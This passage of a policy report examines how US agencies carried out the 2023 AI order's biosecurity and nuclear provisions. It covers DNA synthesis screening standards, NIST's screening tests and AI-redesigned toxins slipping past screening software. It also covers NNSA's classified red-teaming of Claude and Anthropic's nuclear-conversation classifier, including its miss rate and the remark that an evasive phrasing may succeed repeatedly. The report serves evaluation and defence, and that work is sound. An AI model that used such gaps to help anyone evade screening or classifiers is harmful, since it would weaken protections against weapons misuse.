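Existing law covered part of the gap. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that providers may not sell certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorized people, whoever is paying, so they must at least screen for those sequences. The framework's first stage relied on the same official lists. For private orders, the main thing missing was therefore a duty to check customers who ordered listed sequences that anyone could legally buy.

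The order had not settled whether a laboratory with a grant could use private money to buy from a provider that did not comply. Johns Hopkins' *Frequently Asked Questions* still did not answer the question, and for simplicity advised laboratories to buy only from attesting companies.

*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued for extending screening to the whole market. Congress had considered a broader approach before the order. The Senate's 2023 pandemic preparedness package included a bill by Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd to set screening requirements for providers.

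### Orders divided among sellers

A provider that examines each order separately may miss a customer who buys a sequence of concern in pieces. OSTP recognized this but delayed the requirement to look for such patterns until October 2026, and the requirement would then cover only one customer's purchases from one company.

The framework did not require companies to compare their orders with competitors', and it created no system for doing so. OSTP wrote that providers' records might help identify people who bought from several sellers, and that joint efforts to find them "may become part of future adherence standards".

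There were reasons for caution about sharing security information, since companies compete with one another and their customers' orders often reveal unpublished research or products in development. The framework itself required providers to protect that information. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal "safe harbor" to protect companies when they share security information. Congress would probably have to create it, because an executive order cannot change the laws that make companies wary of sharing. OSTP could still have used the time before October 2026 to set out what companies should share and with whom.

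### The cost to small firms and universities

The government's published cost estimate covers only the form. It assumes that 60 companies would each spend 20 minutes a year on it, for a total of 20 hours worth $976.20, or about $16 per company. The CDC states in its paperwork that the form adds no burden on small businesses beyond what the framework already requires, but does not estimate that burden. A small provider would need screening software, someone able to judge the results, and time to question customers. The planned move to screening 50-letter stretches would add to the work.

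Free tools could reduce the first of these costs. OSTP allowed open-source software, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, has developed one such tool, the Common Mechanism. But software cannot replace a reviewer who interviews customers, and a firm with few employees has fewer orders over which to spread that reviewer's salary.

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that uniform standards support innovation and guard against regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The argument has some merit, because a common rule stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones. But the paper draws on interviews with DNA companies and with scientists who had publicly supported screening legislation, so it may underrepresent the firms that would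 struggle most to comply.

University core facilities that sold DNA to researchers on campus had the same duties as commercial providers. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* describes these facilities as ill-equipped to screen customers. University biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals, who also handle laboratory inspections, training and accidents.

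Laboratories that bought their DNA from outside only had to look for an attestation. But researchers often pay with university credit cards, which usually bypass advance approval, and tight budgets push them toward the cheapest seller. A university could therefore breach the terms of a grant without its purchasing office knowing about the order.

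## NIST's standards and tests for DNA screening, 2024 to 2026

When DNA companies began signing attestations in 2024, they had no common way to check whether their screening worked. Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *Workshop Report* that there were no shared materials or methods for testing the software that looks for dangerous sequences. Section 4.4(b)(ii) of the 2023 order assigned this problem to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

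### Four requests and what came of them

NIST gave the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) a grant to collect the industry's views. EBRC held six online workshops between April and August 2024 and a two-day meeting in September, with DNA companies, software developers, researchers and officials. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) contains the conclusions and NIST's draft guide for providers.

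| What the order asked for | What exists | Who produced it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications for effective screening | Pass marks for screening 200-letter sequences, but no full specification | NIST, after trials with six software tools | June 2025 |
| Practices for managing databases of sequences of concern | Advice on security and upkeep | EBRC, under the NIST grant | January 2025 |
| Implementation guides | A draft guide for providers | NIST, with workshop participants and members of the industry consortium | January 2025 |
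| Conformity assessment | A public test data set, then a monthly blind test | NIST, with three outside organizations that run the monthly test | May and August 2025 |

Epstein and colleagues write that NIST had produced none of the four before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This is fair if only finished documents count, but NIST was already trying out its test set in July 2024, and the draft guide was complete enough for EBRC to publish it in January 2025.

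The guide lists information a provider may collect and steps it may take to support its attestation. In October 2026, NIST's programme page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, still described the guide as a draft. According to the same page, NIST contributed to international standards on synthetic DNA, including one on genes and gene fragments that the standards body ISO published in 2024. An ISO standard on sequence screening is only under consideration.

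EBRC gave most of the advice on databases. It recommended stronger protection for any database that contains unencrypted sequences from new threats or unregulated organisms, and a funded plan for keeping each database up to date. It did not settle whether there should be one central database. Workshop participants saw no easy way to decide who would choose its contents, pay for it and maintain it, and they disagreed about how widely to share it.

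### How to test a screening tool

To test screening software, somebody collects a set of sequences and labels each one as either a sequence of concern or harmless. The software then flags or clears every sequence without access to the labels. Three numbers summarize the result:

- sensitivity = sequences of concern flagged ÷ all sequences of concern in the test
- false-alarm rate = harmless sequences flagged ÷ all harmless sequences in the test
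- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all sequences in the test

Sensitivity falls with every missed hazard. Accuracy mixes misses and false alarms together, so two tools with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

Labeling the sequences is the hard part of building a screening test set. A working group of the industry consortium IGSC built a prototype set in 2024, and Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024), in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, attributed the difficulty to the breadth of biological risks and the ambiguous ways people define them. NIST made labeling easier by choosing sequences whose labels it expected everyone to agree on.

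*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset. To select the hazards, NIST took genes that public databases link to disease and kept those from regulated bacteria and viruses. It then compared them with about 62,000 complete genomes to find 200-letter pieces that occur only in regulated organisms. The harmless sequences came from ten genomes, five of ordinary bacteria and five of viruses that infect bacteria. The set had 499 hazards and 500 harmless pieces, in random order and without names. Four developers ran it through their own tools, and NIST ran two other tools itself. NIST (2025) published the set for anyone to download in May 2025.

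The paper does not reveal which tool is which. It gives rates, from which the counts in this table follow.

| Tool | Hazards missed, of 499 | False alarms, of 500 | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| B | 17 | 0 | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| C | 2 | 11 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| D | 1 | 17 | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| E | 24 | 3 | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| F | 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

All six tools matched NIST's label on 923 of the 999 sequences, and their majority vote matched it on all 999. This agreement is encouraging but expected, because the test left out the doubtful cases.

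### Misses against false alarms

Tools B and D have almost the same accuracy but make different kinds of error. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 sequences in a month, 100 of which are of concern. Tool B would miss about three of the 100 and raise no false alarms. Tool D would probably catch all 100, but it would also flag about 330 of the 9,900 harmless sequences. If each false alarm takes half an hour to review, reviewers would need about 165 extra hours to catch three more sequences. Most people who order such sequences are legitimate researchers, so the argument for Tool D depends on the rare month when one of those three was ordered by someone who meant harm.

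False alarms can also weaken security. Laird and colleagues point out that a long queue of them tires reviewers, who may then approve a real hazard.

The example is only a rough guide to a real company's workload, which depends on what its customers order. Of the 33 harmless sequences that at least one tool flagged, 17 came from one laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is safe but has some close relatives on the export-control list. Researchers use this strain constantly, so providers probably see its genes often.

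Developers can reduce false alarms without missing more hazards, at least up to a point. NIST also had results from an older version of one of the tools, from before the developers worked to agree on what to flag. That version gave wrong answers on 138 sequences that none of the six current tools got wrong. After its developer aligned its database with the others, the tool performed as well as they did.

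NIST set pass marks that put catching hazards ahead of avoiding false alarms. A provider has to flag more than 95 percent of the hazards but needs an overall accuracy of only 75 percent. On a test with 200 hazards and 200 harmless sequences, a provider could flag every hazard, wrongly flag 99 of the harmless sequences and still pass. Software that flagged everything would fail, with an accuracy of 50 percent. When NIST chose the marks, all the tested tools could already meet both. The marks exclude companies with poor or no screening but give the better ones no reason to improve. This was deliberate, since Laird and colleagues describe the baseline as "a minimum acceptable level of performance".

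### Monthly tests and twelve real orders

Testing the software does not show how well a DNA company uses it, because two companies can run the same tool with different settings. In August 2025 NIST therefore began monthly tests for the companies. The hosts are IBBIS and SecureDNA, non-profits that also make screening tools, and MITRE, which runs research centers for the government. Each month's set has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are hazards, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count toward the score. The unscored sequences hide which ones count and let NIST try out candidates for later tests. A company marks each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and sends its answers to the host, which passes the results to NIST without the company's name.

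By July 2026 the median provider had a sensitivity of 96.75 percent and an accuracy of 97.88 percent. That sensitivity means missing six or seven hazards out of 200, and missing ten would mean failure. The medians do not show how the weakest companies did, and NIST did not publish how many companies took part or how many failed. Participation is voluntary, so the companies with the worst screening are probably missing. Because the results are anonymous, scientists cannot use them to choose a provider.

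The monthly test doesn't cover what a company does after flagging an order, and a flag is useful only if the company then asks the customer sensible questions. NIST learned something about this from its own routine purchases of harmless viral DNA fragments, which it uses to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. In June 2025 one provider flagged such an order because it contained a piece of the smallpox virus, and questioned NIST before filling it. NIST then sent the same order to other companies to see what they would do.

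Of the twelve orders, nine led to at least some follow-up before the company supplied the DNA. The other three went through without questions. NIST says the company may not have screened the order, its software may have judged the sequence safe, or it may have recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The first would be a serious failure and the third would be reasonable, but NIST does not say how many orders fell into each group. A federal measurement agency is also unlikely to arouse suspicion, so the exercise cannot show how these companies would treat a suspicious customer.

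### The stress tests that Homeland Security did not deliver

Section 4.4(b)(iv) of the order assigned tougher testing to the Department of Homeland Security and gave it until 26 October 2024 to develop a method. According to Epstein and colleagues, the department had not produced one when Trump revoked the order. There is no public sign that it did so later, or that it wrote any of the annual reports the order required.

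NIST's monthly tests and its twelve purchases do part of this work, but neither is a stress test in the executive order's sense. NIST tells companies when they are taking the monthly test, and the purchases began as routine business. An adversarial test would use unannounced orders from buyers with invented identities, as a reporter for *The Guardian* did in 2006. It would need legal protection and probably the FBI's cooperation, which a security department can arrange more easily than a measurement agency.

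### What counts as a sequence of concern

Some of the tools' answers that were marked wrong in NIST's trial reflected disagreements about the labels. NIST had labelled one gene a hazard, but a tool cleared it because it does routine metabolic work in many bacteria. The database NIST used lists the gene as a virulence factor, and the evidence includes experiments in which disabling it weakened the bacterium. Health department guidance does not settle the matter because it does not define the routine genes that companies may ignore.

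Such cases reflect an older argument over whether to judge a sequence by its origin, using the official lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, or by its function, using evidence that it helps to cause harm. OSTP added an exemption for harmless genes of regulated organisms to the 2024 framework in September. Epstein and colleagues see this as a significant break with the list-based approach.

Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025) want to go further in *The Case for Limiting ‘Sequences of Concern’*. The 23 authors include three NIST scientists, several developers of screening software and a Twist Bioscience employee. They accept lists for viruses, whose small genomes consist almost entirely of material for attacking a host. Of the COVID-19 virus's 27 proteins, 24 directly exploit the host. Bacterial genomes contain a much smaller proportion of such material. Fewer than two dozen of the anthrax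 bacterium's roughly 5,700 genes, or about 0.35 percent, have a documented role in disease.

For everything except viruses, the paper would therefore require published experiments showing that a sequence, or one closely resembling it, can make a microbe harmful. Evidence that a pathogen becomes weaker without the gene would not be enough. Scientists do not know what 40 to 60 percent of predicted genes do, and the paper argues that a provider has no grounds to question a customer about a gene just because it comes from a listed organism.

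The main objection to a rule that waits for published evidence is that a gene nobody understands may still be dangerous. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) give the best example in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*. About 300 genes of *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, are involved in manipulating the cells it infects, but researchers know what fewer than half of them do. The rule would clear the rest. The paper's partial answer is that a gene nobody understands is also hard to misuse. That seems right for a person who relies on the scientific literature, but it will become less convincing if AI models get good at predicting what unstudied genes do.

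Lists are also practical because a company can apply one without making a scientific judgement. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues that vague definitions leave the provider to decide what is dangerous, at the risk of breaking the rules if it is too lax or losing customers if it is too strict. Godbold and colleagues propose a standard government list of harmful sequences. They admit that the list could help somebody with bad intentions, and they leave open who should see it.

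The industry has begun to write its own definition. IGSC's working group grew into the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which includes DNA companies, software developers, policymakers and scientists. Alexanian and colleagues report that the consortium assembled about 1.1 million sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, their unregulated relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. It ran them through four screening tools, which gave clear, matching results for 80.5 percent of the sequences, but for only 52.8 percent of those from regulated organisms and toxins. Much of the remainder were poorly understood genes, especially from fungi, that no tool flagged but too few tools positively cleared. The results conflicted outright for 4.4 percent of the whole collection.

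The tools all agreed on 92 percent of NIST's sequences because NIST had picked clear cases, so 95 percent sensitivity on that test is weak evidence of how a company handles unclear ones.

Over eleven months the consortium's members proposed rules, debated them and voted, then relabelled the sequences that the accepted rules covered. This cut conflicts over regulated viruses by 44.3 percent and all conflicts by 10.7 percent. The first version of the rules, from September 2025, covers viruses that could cause a human pandemic, controlled toxins and some classes of low-risk genes. For 2026, the consortium planned rules for most of the dangerous bacteria and fungi, rules for pathogens that no government regulates, and function-based criteria. The participating developers have updated their software to match the rules. This makes companies' screening more consistent, but an error in a rule will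 now affect all of the updated tools.

### AI-designed proteins

Both definitions assume that a dangerous sequence resembles one that scientists already know. Around the time Biden signed the order, a team at Microsoft began confidentially testing that assumption. The team published its results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The researchers found that existing screening software could not reliably detect harmful proteins that freely available AI tools had redesigned. They then worked with developers on updates that greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work.

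The press concentrated on the first finding. Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reported the worst case, in which up to all variants of one toxin, ricin, had escaped screening before the update. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says more cautiously that "most" of the redesigned toxins might evade screening. The team took ten months to develop the fix, which DNA companies around the world received before the paper came out. Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher at the Broad Institute who was not involved, told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that the paper was among the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem.

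The work was a computer simulation, so it could not show whether redesigned toxins that escape the software still work as toxins, and they are dangerous only if they do. NIST tested this with Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, using safe proteins as stand-ins. The AI tools produced proteins with predicted shapes similar to the originals, but the proteins did not necessarily keep their function. NIST has since worked with Harvard Medical School and the Align Foundation to measure the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models, and found that some models do considerably better than others. A later round with the company Profluent covered about 40,000 variants and took just over two months. The reassuring result from the first study applies only to the tools it tested, but at that speed NIST could check new design tools as they appear.

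Updating the software is also only a temporary remedy. CSIS calls fixed lists of regulated sequences an increasingly inadequate defense, although it adds that designing novel organisms was well beyond the best AI systems of 2025. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper from May 2026, proposes software that predicts what a protein does even when its sequence is unfamiliar. It suggests starting with toxins as the easiest case, and argues that the task is feasible because working proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. Much of the *Science* paper's team returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues).

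In January 2025, EBRC recommended that NIST's AI Safety Institute help the industry regularly check its screening software against the latest design tools. NIST's published test set contains only natural sequences, so a company could pass a test like it even if its software couldn't detect any redesigned toxins. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is developing tests that cover redesigned toxins.

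### NIST's position in late 2026

NIST's programme continued after the order that started it was revoked, and most of its testing happened after the revocation. In October 2026, NIST was still working on a test set for 50-letter sequences, the length that the 2024 framework had planned to require from that month. The delay was in the test set, since the six tools in NIST's trial could already screen sequences that short.

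NIST's programme page gives no budget or staff numbers, so it is difficult to say how much the government spends on this work. The published papers suggest that the group is small, since only two of the 18 people who wrote the tool comparison work at NIST. The three hosts of the monthly test take part under cooperative research agreements, which let a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with a partner but not pay it, so the tests depend partly on what outside organizations can afford.

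That arrangement suited a voluntary program, but the national screening policy of 5 November 2026 makes NIST responsible for a certification scheme's standards and test protocols. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* had recommended building enforceable rules on NIST's benchmarks, which it called "maturing". EBRC wanted Congress to direct NIST to continue the work, which would have made it more secure than a president's instructions could. The bills on AI and biology that the Congressional Research Service describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) would have given NIST other jobs, such as setting standards for biological data used to train AI models.

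## Nuclear and radiological testing of AI models by the Energy Department, 2024 to 2026

Section 4.1(b) of the 2023 order required the Energy Department to build tools for testing AI models. The department did the nuclear part of this work out of public view, mostly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), because a set of questions and correct answers about nuclear weapons would be classified. NIST, by contrast, could publish its test set for DNA screening because every sequence in it was already public. Public information about the nuclear work comes from budget papers, short official statements and the accounts of one company, Anthropic.

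### Seven laboratories with testbeds

Biden gave the department until 26 July 2024 to plan its evaluation tools and "testbeds" and to begin building them. The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", and told the department to use existing solutions where it could.

On the day of the deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported this task as complete. According to the fact sheet, the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and evaluation tools and used them to study risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. The fact sheet linked to a web page about the testbeds, but the department does not appear to have published the plan.

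The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked computers. Many exist to try out new kinds of chip, which the department had done for decades. They are also suitable for testing AI models, because some can hold classified data and the department does not compete with the companies whose models it examines. Laboratory staff used them for red-teaming, and the department lent them to other agencies for work on risks that included weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to tell how much of this the order caused, since the computers and many of the experts were already there.

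For chemical and biological risks, the department mainly supplied expertise to others. The department's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced an agreement for its laboratories to help the AI Safety Institute at NIST, including with classified tests of advanced models' chemical and biological knowledge. The national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the department more testing work, and from November its experts sat on an interagency AI testing taskforce, according to the Department of Energy (2024).

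The department kept the lead on nuclear and radiological testing. In *AI*, an undated overview, it says it leads the evaluation of frontier models for these risks, through NNSA, on behalf of the whole government. Biden had left radiological weapons off the list of threats that the new tools had to cover, but NNSA included them.

### Why a company cannot mark its own nuclear test

The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. This information is secret from the moment it is created, so under the government's interpretation, a person who has never seen an official document can create Restricted Data by working out a weapon design at home.

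The courts have hardly tested that reading. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose writer had worked from public sources. The government dropped the case within months, after similar material appeared elsewhere.

A language model can likewise combine public facts into a statement that nobody has published. A company has no lawful way to check that statement against secret documents. It could hire a retired weapons designer, but the designer would still be bound by secrecy and could not tell colleagues which of the model's answers were correct. The company could neither check the designer's judgement nor write it down in its own offices.

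Secrecy also limits what the government can tell the company. Confirming that an answer is right discloses a secret, and explaining why an answer is wrong helps someone narrow down the right one. The questions are also sensitive, because a precise question reveals which steps the government considers difficult, so NNSA cannot type them into a company's public website. The company has to supply a copy of the model that runs on a computer system approved for classified information, and NNSA has to turn what it learns into advice that people without clearances may read.

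A company can still do part of the testing by checking how its model answers questions about published physics, reactor engineering and radiation safety, and whether it refuses obviously malicious requests.

### What is public about the testing of Claude

Anthropic says its partnership with NNSA began in April 2024. On 22 May, Hruby and Adams (2024), two of NNSA's leaders, told a Senate committee that the agency was "red teaming artificial intelligence models for proliferation risks", but did not name a company. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first made Anthropic's role public in November. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024), the model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet, a version of Anthropic's chatbot.

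Anthropic began the test by installing what was then one of its most advanced models in a Top Secret computing environment. NNSA staff then systematically questioned the model to find out whether it could create or worsen nuclear risks. They gave Anthropic feedback and later tested successive versions of Claude in NNSA's own secure cloud. Marina Favaro, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, described this process to *WIRED*, and Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reproduces her comments.

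Neither side has published the number of testers, the questions or how NNSA scored the answers. It is also unclear whether the testers tried to get around Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests, and whether they compared its answers with what a person could find in a library or with a search engine. That comparison matters because a model's clear explanation of a 1940s design may alarm a tester but adds little if the same explanation is already in print.

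Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. NNSA could advise the company but not block a release. There is no public record of Anthropic delaying or changing a model because of an NNSA result.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the national laboratories to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or harmless. It is the clearest public example of the "guardrails" that the order directed the department to develop.

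After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some not. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

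Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to release classified material, and Anthropic did not have to show the government what its customers had written. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic reported three results:

- the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts;
- it flagged none of the harmless ones;
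- 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct.

These rates allow a rough reconstruction of the test. The smallest set of more than 300 prompts that fits them would have contained about 230 harmful prompts and 85 harmless ones, with the classifier missing 12 of the harmful prompts. On that estimate, nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless.

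Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in every hundred would still have about a 43 percent chance of making no mistakes on 85. Among 100,000 harmless conversations that touched on nuclear subjects, it would produce about 1,000 false flags, probably many more than the number of genuine attempts to get help with a weapon. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's final figures include prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

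The classifier began raising false alarms after Anthropic applied it to a percentage of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second step, in which an AI system summarizes several flagged conversations together, showed that these were harmless. Anthropic's claim that the test suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions" was therefore too strong, although the two steps together seem to have worked.

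There is less evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude dangerous prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts were sent, so it does not establish how many a skilled adversary could get through. The 5 percent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed in the laboratory test may help a skilled adversary more than a careless one. If the misses were random, someone who asked three separate harmful questions would almost certainly trigger a flag. But they are probably not random, and a phrasing that evades the classifier once may do so again.

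A classifier of this kind works only where the company runs the model on its own computers and can monitor the traffic. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a classifier, so testing such a model for nuclear risks is useful only before the developer publishes the weights.

### Did NNSA test other companies' models?

NNSA's plans extended beyond one partnership. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes the department's budget request for fiscal year 2025, which sought more money for red-teaming "a wide range of open‐source and industry" AI systems. NNSA can test an open model without the developer's permission, since its staff can download the weights and run them on a classified computer.

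No other developer has described an NNSA test of its models in comparable detail. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. It is not publicly known whether any did.

OpenAI's best-known agreement with the national laboratories, from the end of January 2025, gave about 15,000 scientists access to the company's models and put one model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Some of the planned work concerned reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review how the laboratories used the models in this work and advise on safety, whereas in Anthropic's case government experts examined the company's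 model. The Los Alamos deal could have made testing easier, since it put an OpenAI model in a weapons laboratory, but neither party announced a test.

The mix of testing and selling calls for some caution about both firms. While NNSA was examining Claude, Anthropic was working with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government customers. A developer that wants federal contracts benefits from being publicly associated with the nuclear agency, whatever the tests show.

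### Objections to secret tests

Outsiders cannot tell whether a given model passed or what passing meant. NNSA has good reason to keep the details secret, because a published list of the questions a model answered well would show a hostile government which model to use and what to ask it. But the agency could name the models it has tested, or publish how many companies changed something afterwards, without helping anyone build a bomb. NIST releases median scores from its monthly DNA screening tests without identifying the participants. AI companies would be harder to keep anonymous, since only a handful make the most capable models, but a yearly total of models tested would still let Congress see whether testing kept pace with new releases.

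Nearly everything known about how the tests work comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that nuclear misuse is a serious risk and that it has the risk under control. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and the department has confirmed in general terms that it tests frontier models, but neither is an independent evaluation. A university group could not easily evaluate the classified questions, but if Anthropic gave it access, it could test the classifier for false alarms using ordinary nuclear engineering coursework.

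The most important doubt about the testing is whether a lack of information is what keeps anyone from building a nuclear weapon. The *WIRED* article excerpted in Briefly calls making such weapons "a solved problem" and points out that the original science is 80 years old. A terrorist group's main obstacle is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot provide. Governments guard this material closely, and a group would have to steal it or produce it in industrial plants that few countries have.

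This argument is strong against fears about amateurs, but weaker for a government that has, or nearly has, the material and would like to save time on design. The department now puts some of its emphasis on such governments. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which supports its latest budget request, warns that adversaries could use AI to lower the barriers to proliferation, conceal their efforts and open new routes to a weapon. The department also wants to study how AI tools combined with openly available computer codes could improve an adversary's abilities. These codes simulate physical processes, and running them well has traditionally taken training. A model that helped with this could be useful to a weapons program without revealing a secret, and a test made up only of questions and answers might not detect that kind of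 help.

Neither side has much public evidence. There is no known case of a nuclear program that benefited from a language model, and the results that might settle how much current models could help are classified. The case for continued testing rests partly on the possibility that a reassuring result for one model may not hold for the next. An older model may have failed to answer a question because of a gap in its training data that its successor does not share. NNSA's practice of retesting each generation of Claude makes sense for that reason.

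The material for a radiological weapon such as a "dirty bomb" is found in hospitals and factories, and basic information about it is easy to find. Preventing AI models from discussing it therefore reduces the danger only a little, and removing the material reduces it more. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on the 2026 budget, NNSA said it had replaced or was replacing almost 90 percent of the country's cesium-based blood irradiators with devices that do not use radioactive material. These irradiators are hospital machines that contain a highly radioactive source.

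### Testing after the order's revocation

When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, section 4.1(b) stopped binding the department. NNSA's testing did not legally depend on the order, because Biden had told the department to use powers and money it already had. NNSA had a standing mission to understand and counter nuclear threats, which Congress funds every year under the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977. In the same testimony on the 2026 budget, NNSA reported that it was using red-teaming to reduce the risk of an adversary or non-state group exploiting AI. When Anthropic announced the classifier seven months after the revocation, it said NNSA was still evaluating its models.

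The 2027 budget request is the fullest official account of the work under Trump. The program responsible is Nuclear Threat Science, which the department describes as NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Its stated aims include keeping experts who can do "timely evaluations" of the nuclear and radiological knowledge in frontier models, "at appropriate classification levels". The program covers both open and proprietary models and is developing a general framework for judging how advances in AI improve an adversary's nuclear abilities.

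The request would raise the program's budget to $200.1 million, from $148.0 million in each of the two previous years. Besides AI testing, the program studies improvised bombs, lost or stolen foreign weapons and new reactor designs, carries out experiments on nuclear materials, and exchanges classified information with Britain and France. The department does not publish a separate figure for AI, so the 35 percent increase shows only that the office doing the testing may grow.

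Five national laboratories support the program's technical work, though the request does not list them. The request would allocate $127.4 million to Lawrence Livermore, $115.5 million to Los Alamos and $98.1 million to Sandia for the wider counterterrorism and counterproliferation effort, together just over half of the total. These three laboratories design and engineer American nuclear weapons, and their staff are best able to recognize a dangerous answer from an AI model.

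In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret and Restricted Data. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, it was the first cloud that NNSA had authorized for such data across the whole agency. NNSA said the system would support the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to speed up science with AI, and did not mention testing companies' models. Brandon Williams, the head of the agency, explained the reliance on Amazon by saying that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, as it had for decades in high-performance computing. The government's inability to set the pace is also a problem for testing, because NNSA has to examine new models about as fast as companies release them.

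The department's work on energy security went ahead under Trump's policies. In April 2026 it opened the Mjölnir testbed at Lawrence Livermore, where utilities, grid operators and their suppliers can upload AI models, run simulated attacks on them, and compare how easily they leak information or can be manipulated, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) names Trump's AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission as the policies behind it. The testbed would also have fitted Biden's instructions on critical infrastructure. However, it tests whether attackers can harm an AI system, not whether the system could help someone make a weapon.

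In late 2026 the Department of Energy still listed the testing of AI models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats first among its contributions to security. The list appears on its web page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

Congress has not made this testing permanent. Senator Joe Manchin's 2024 bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, cited section 4.1(b) in its findings and would have set up a dedicated AI program in the department. It did not pass, so NNSA can keep testing models as long as its leaders want to and its budget allows. AI companies can still decline to provide their models.

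## The biosecurity study, the federal data reviews and the guidance on misuse, 2024 to 2025

NNSA kept most of its work on AI secret, but three other tasks in the 2023 order were meant to produce written advice. The National Academies studied how AI models trained on biological data affect biosecurity. The Chief Data Officers Council, made up of the officials in charge of data at federal agencies, wrote guidelines for reviewing government data that could help someone build a CBRN weapon. NIST drafted guidance for AI developers on preventing misuse of their models. All three were unfinished or unpublished when Trump revoked the order.

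| Task | Who did it | Due | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity study, section 4.4(a)(ii) | National Academies, for the Defense Department | Contract by 27 February 2024, no date for the study | Report in March 2025 |
| Data guidelines, section 4.7(a) | Chief Data Officers Council | 26 July 2024 | Guidelines sent to the White House budget office by December 2024, apparently never published |
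| Data reviews, section 4.7(b) | All agencies | 180 days after the guidelines | No published review |
| Guidance on misuse, section 4.1(a)(ii) | NIST's AI Safety Institute | 26 July 2024 | Draft on the due date, second draft in January 2025, no known final version |

### A study that left out chatbots

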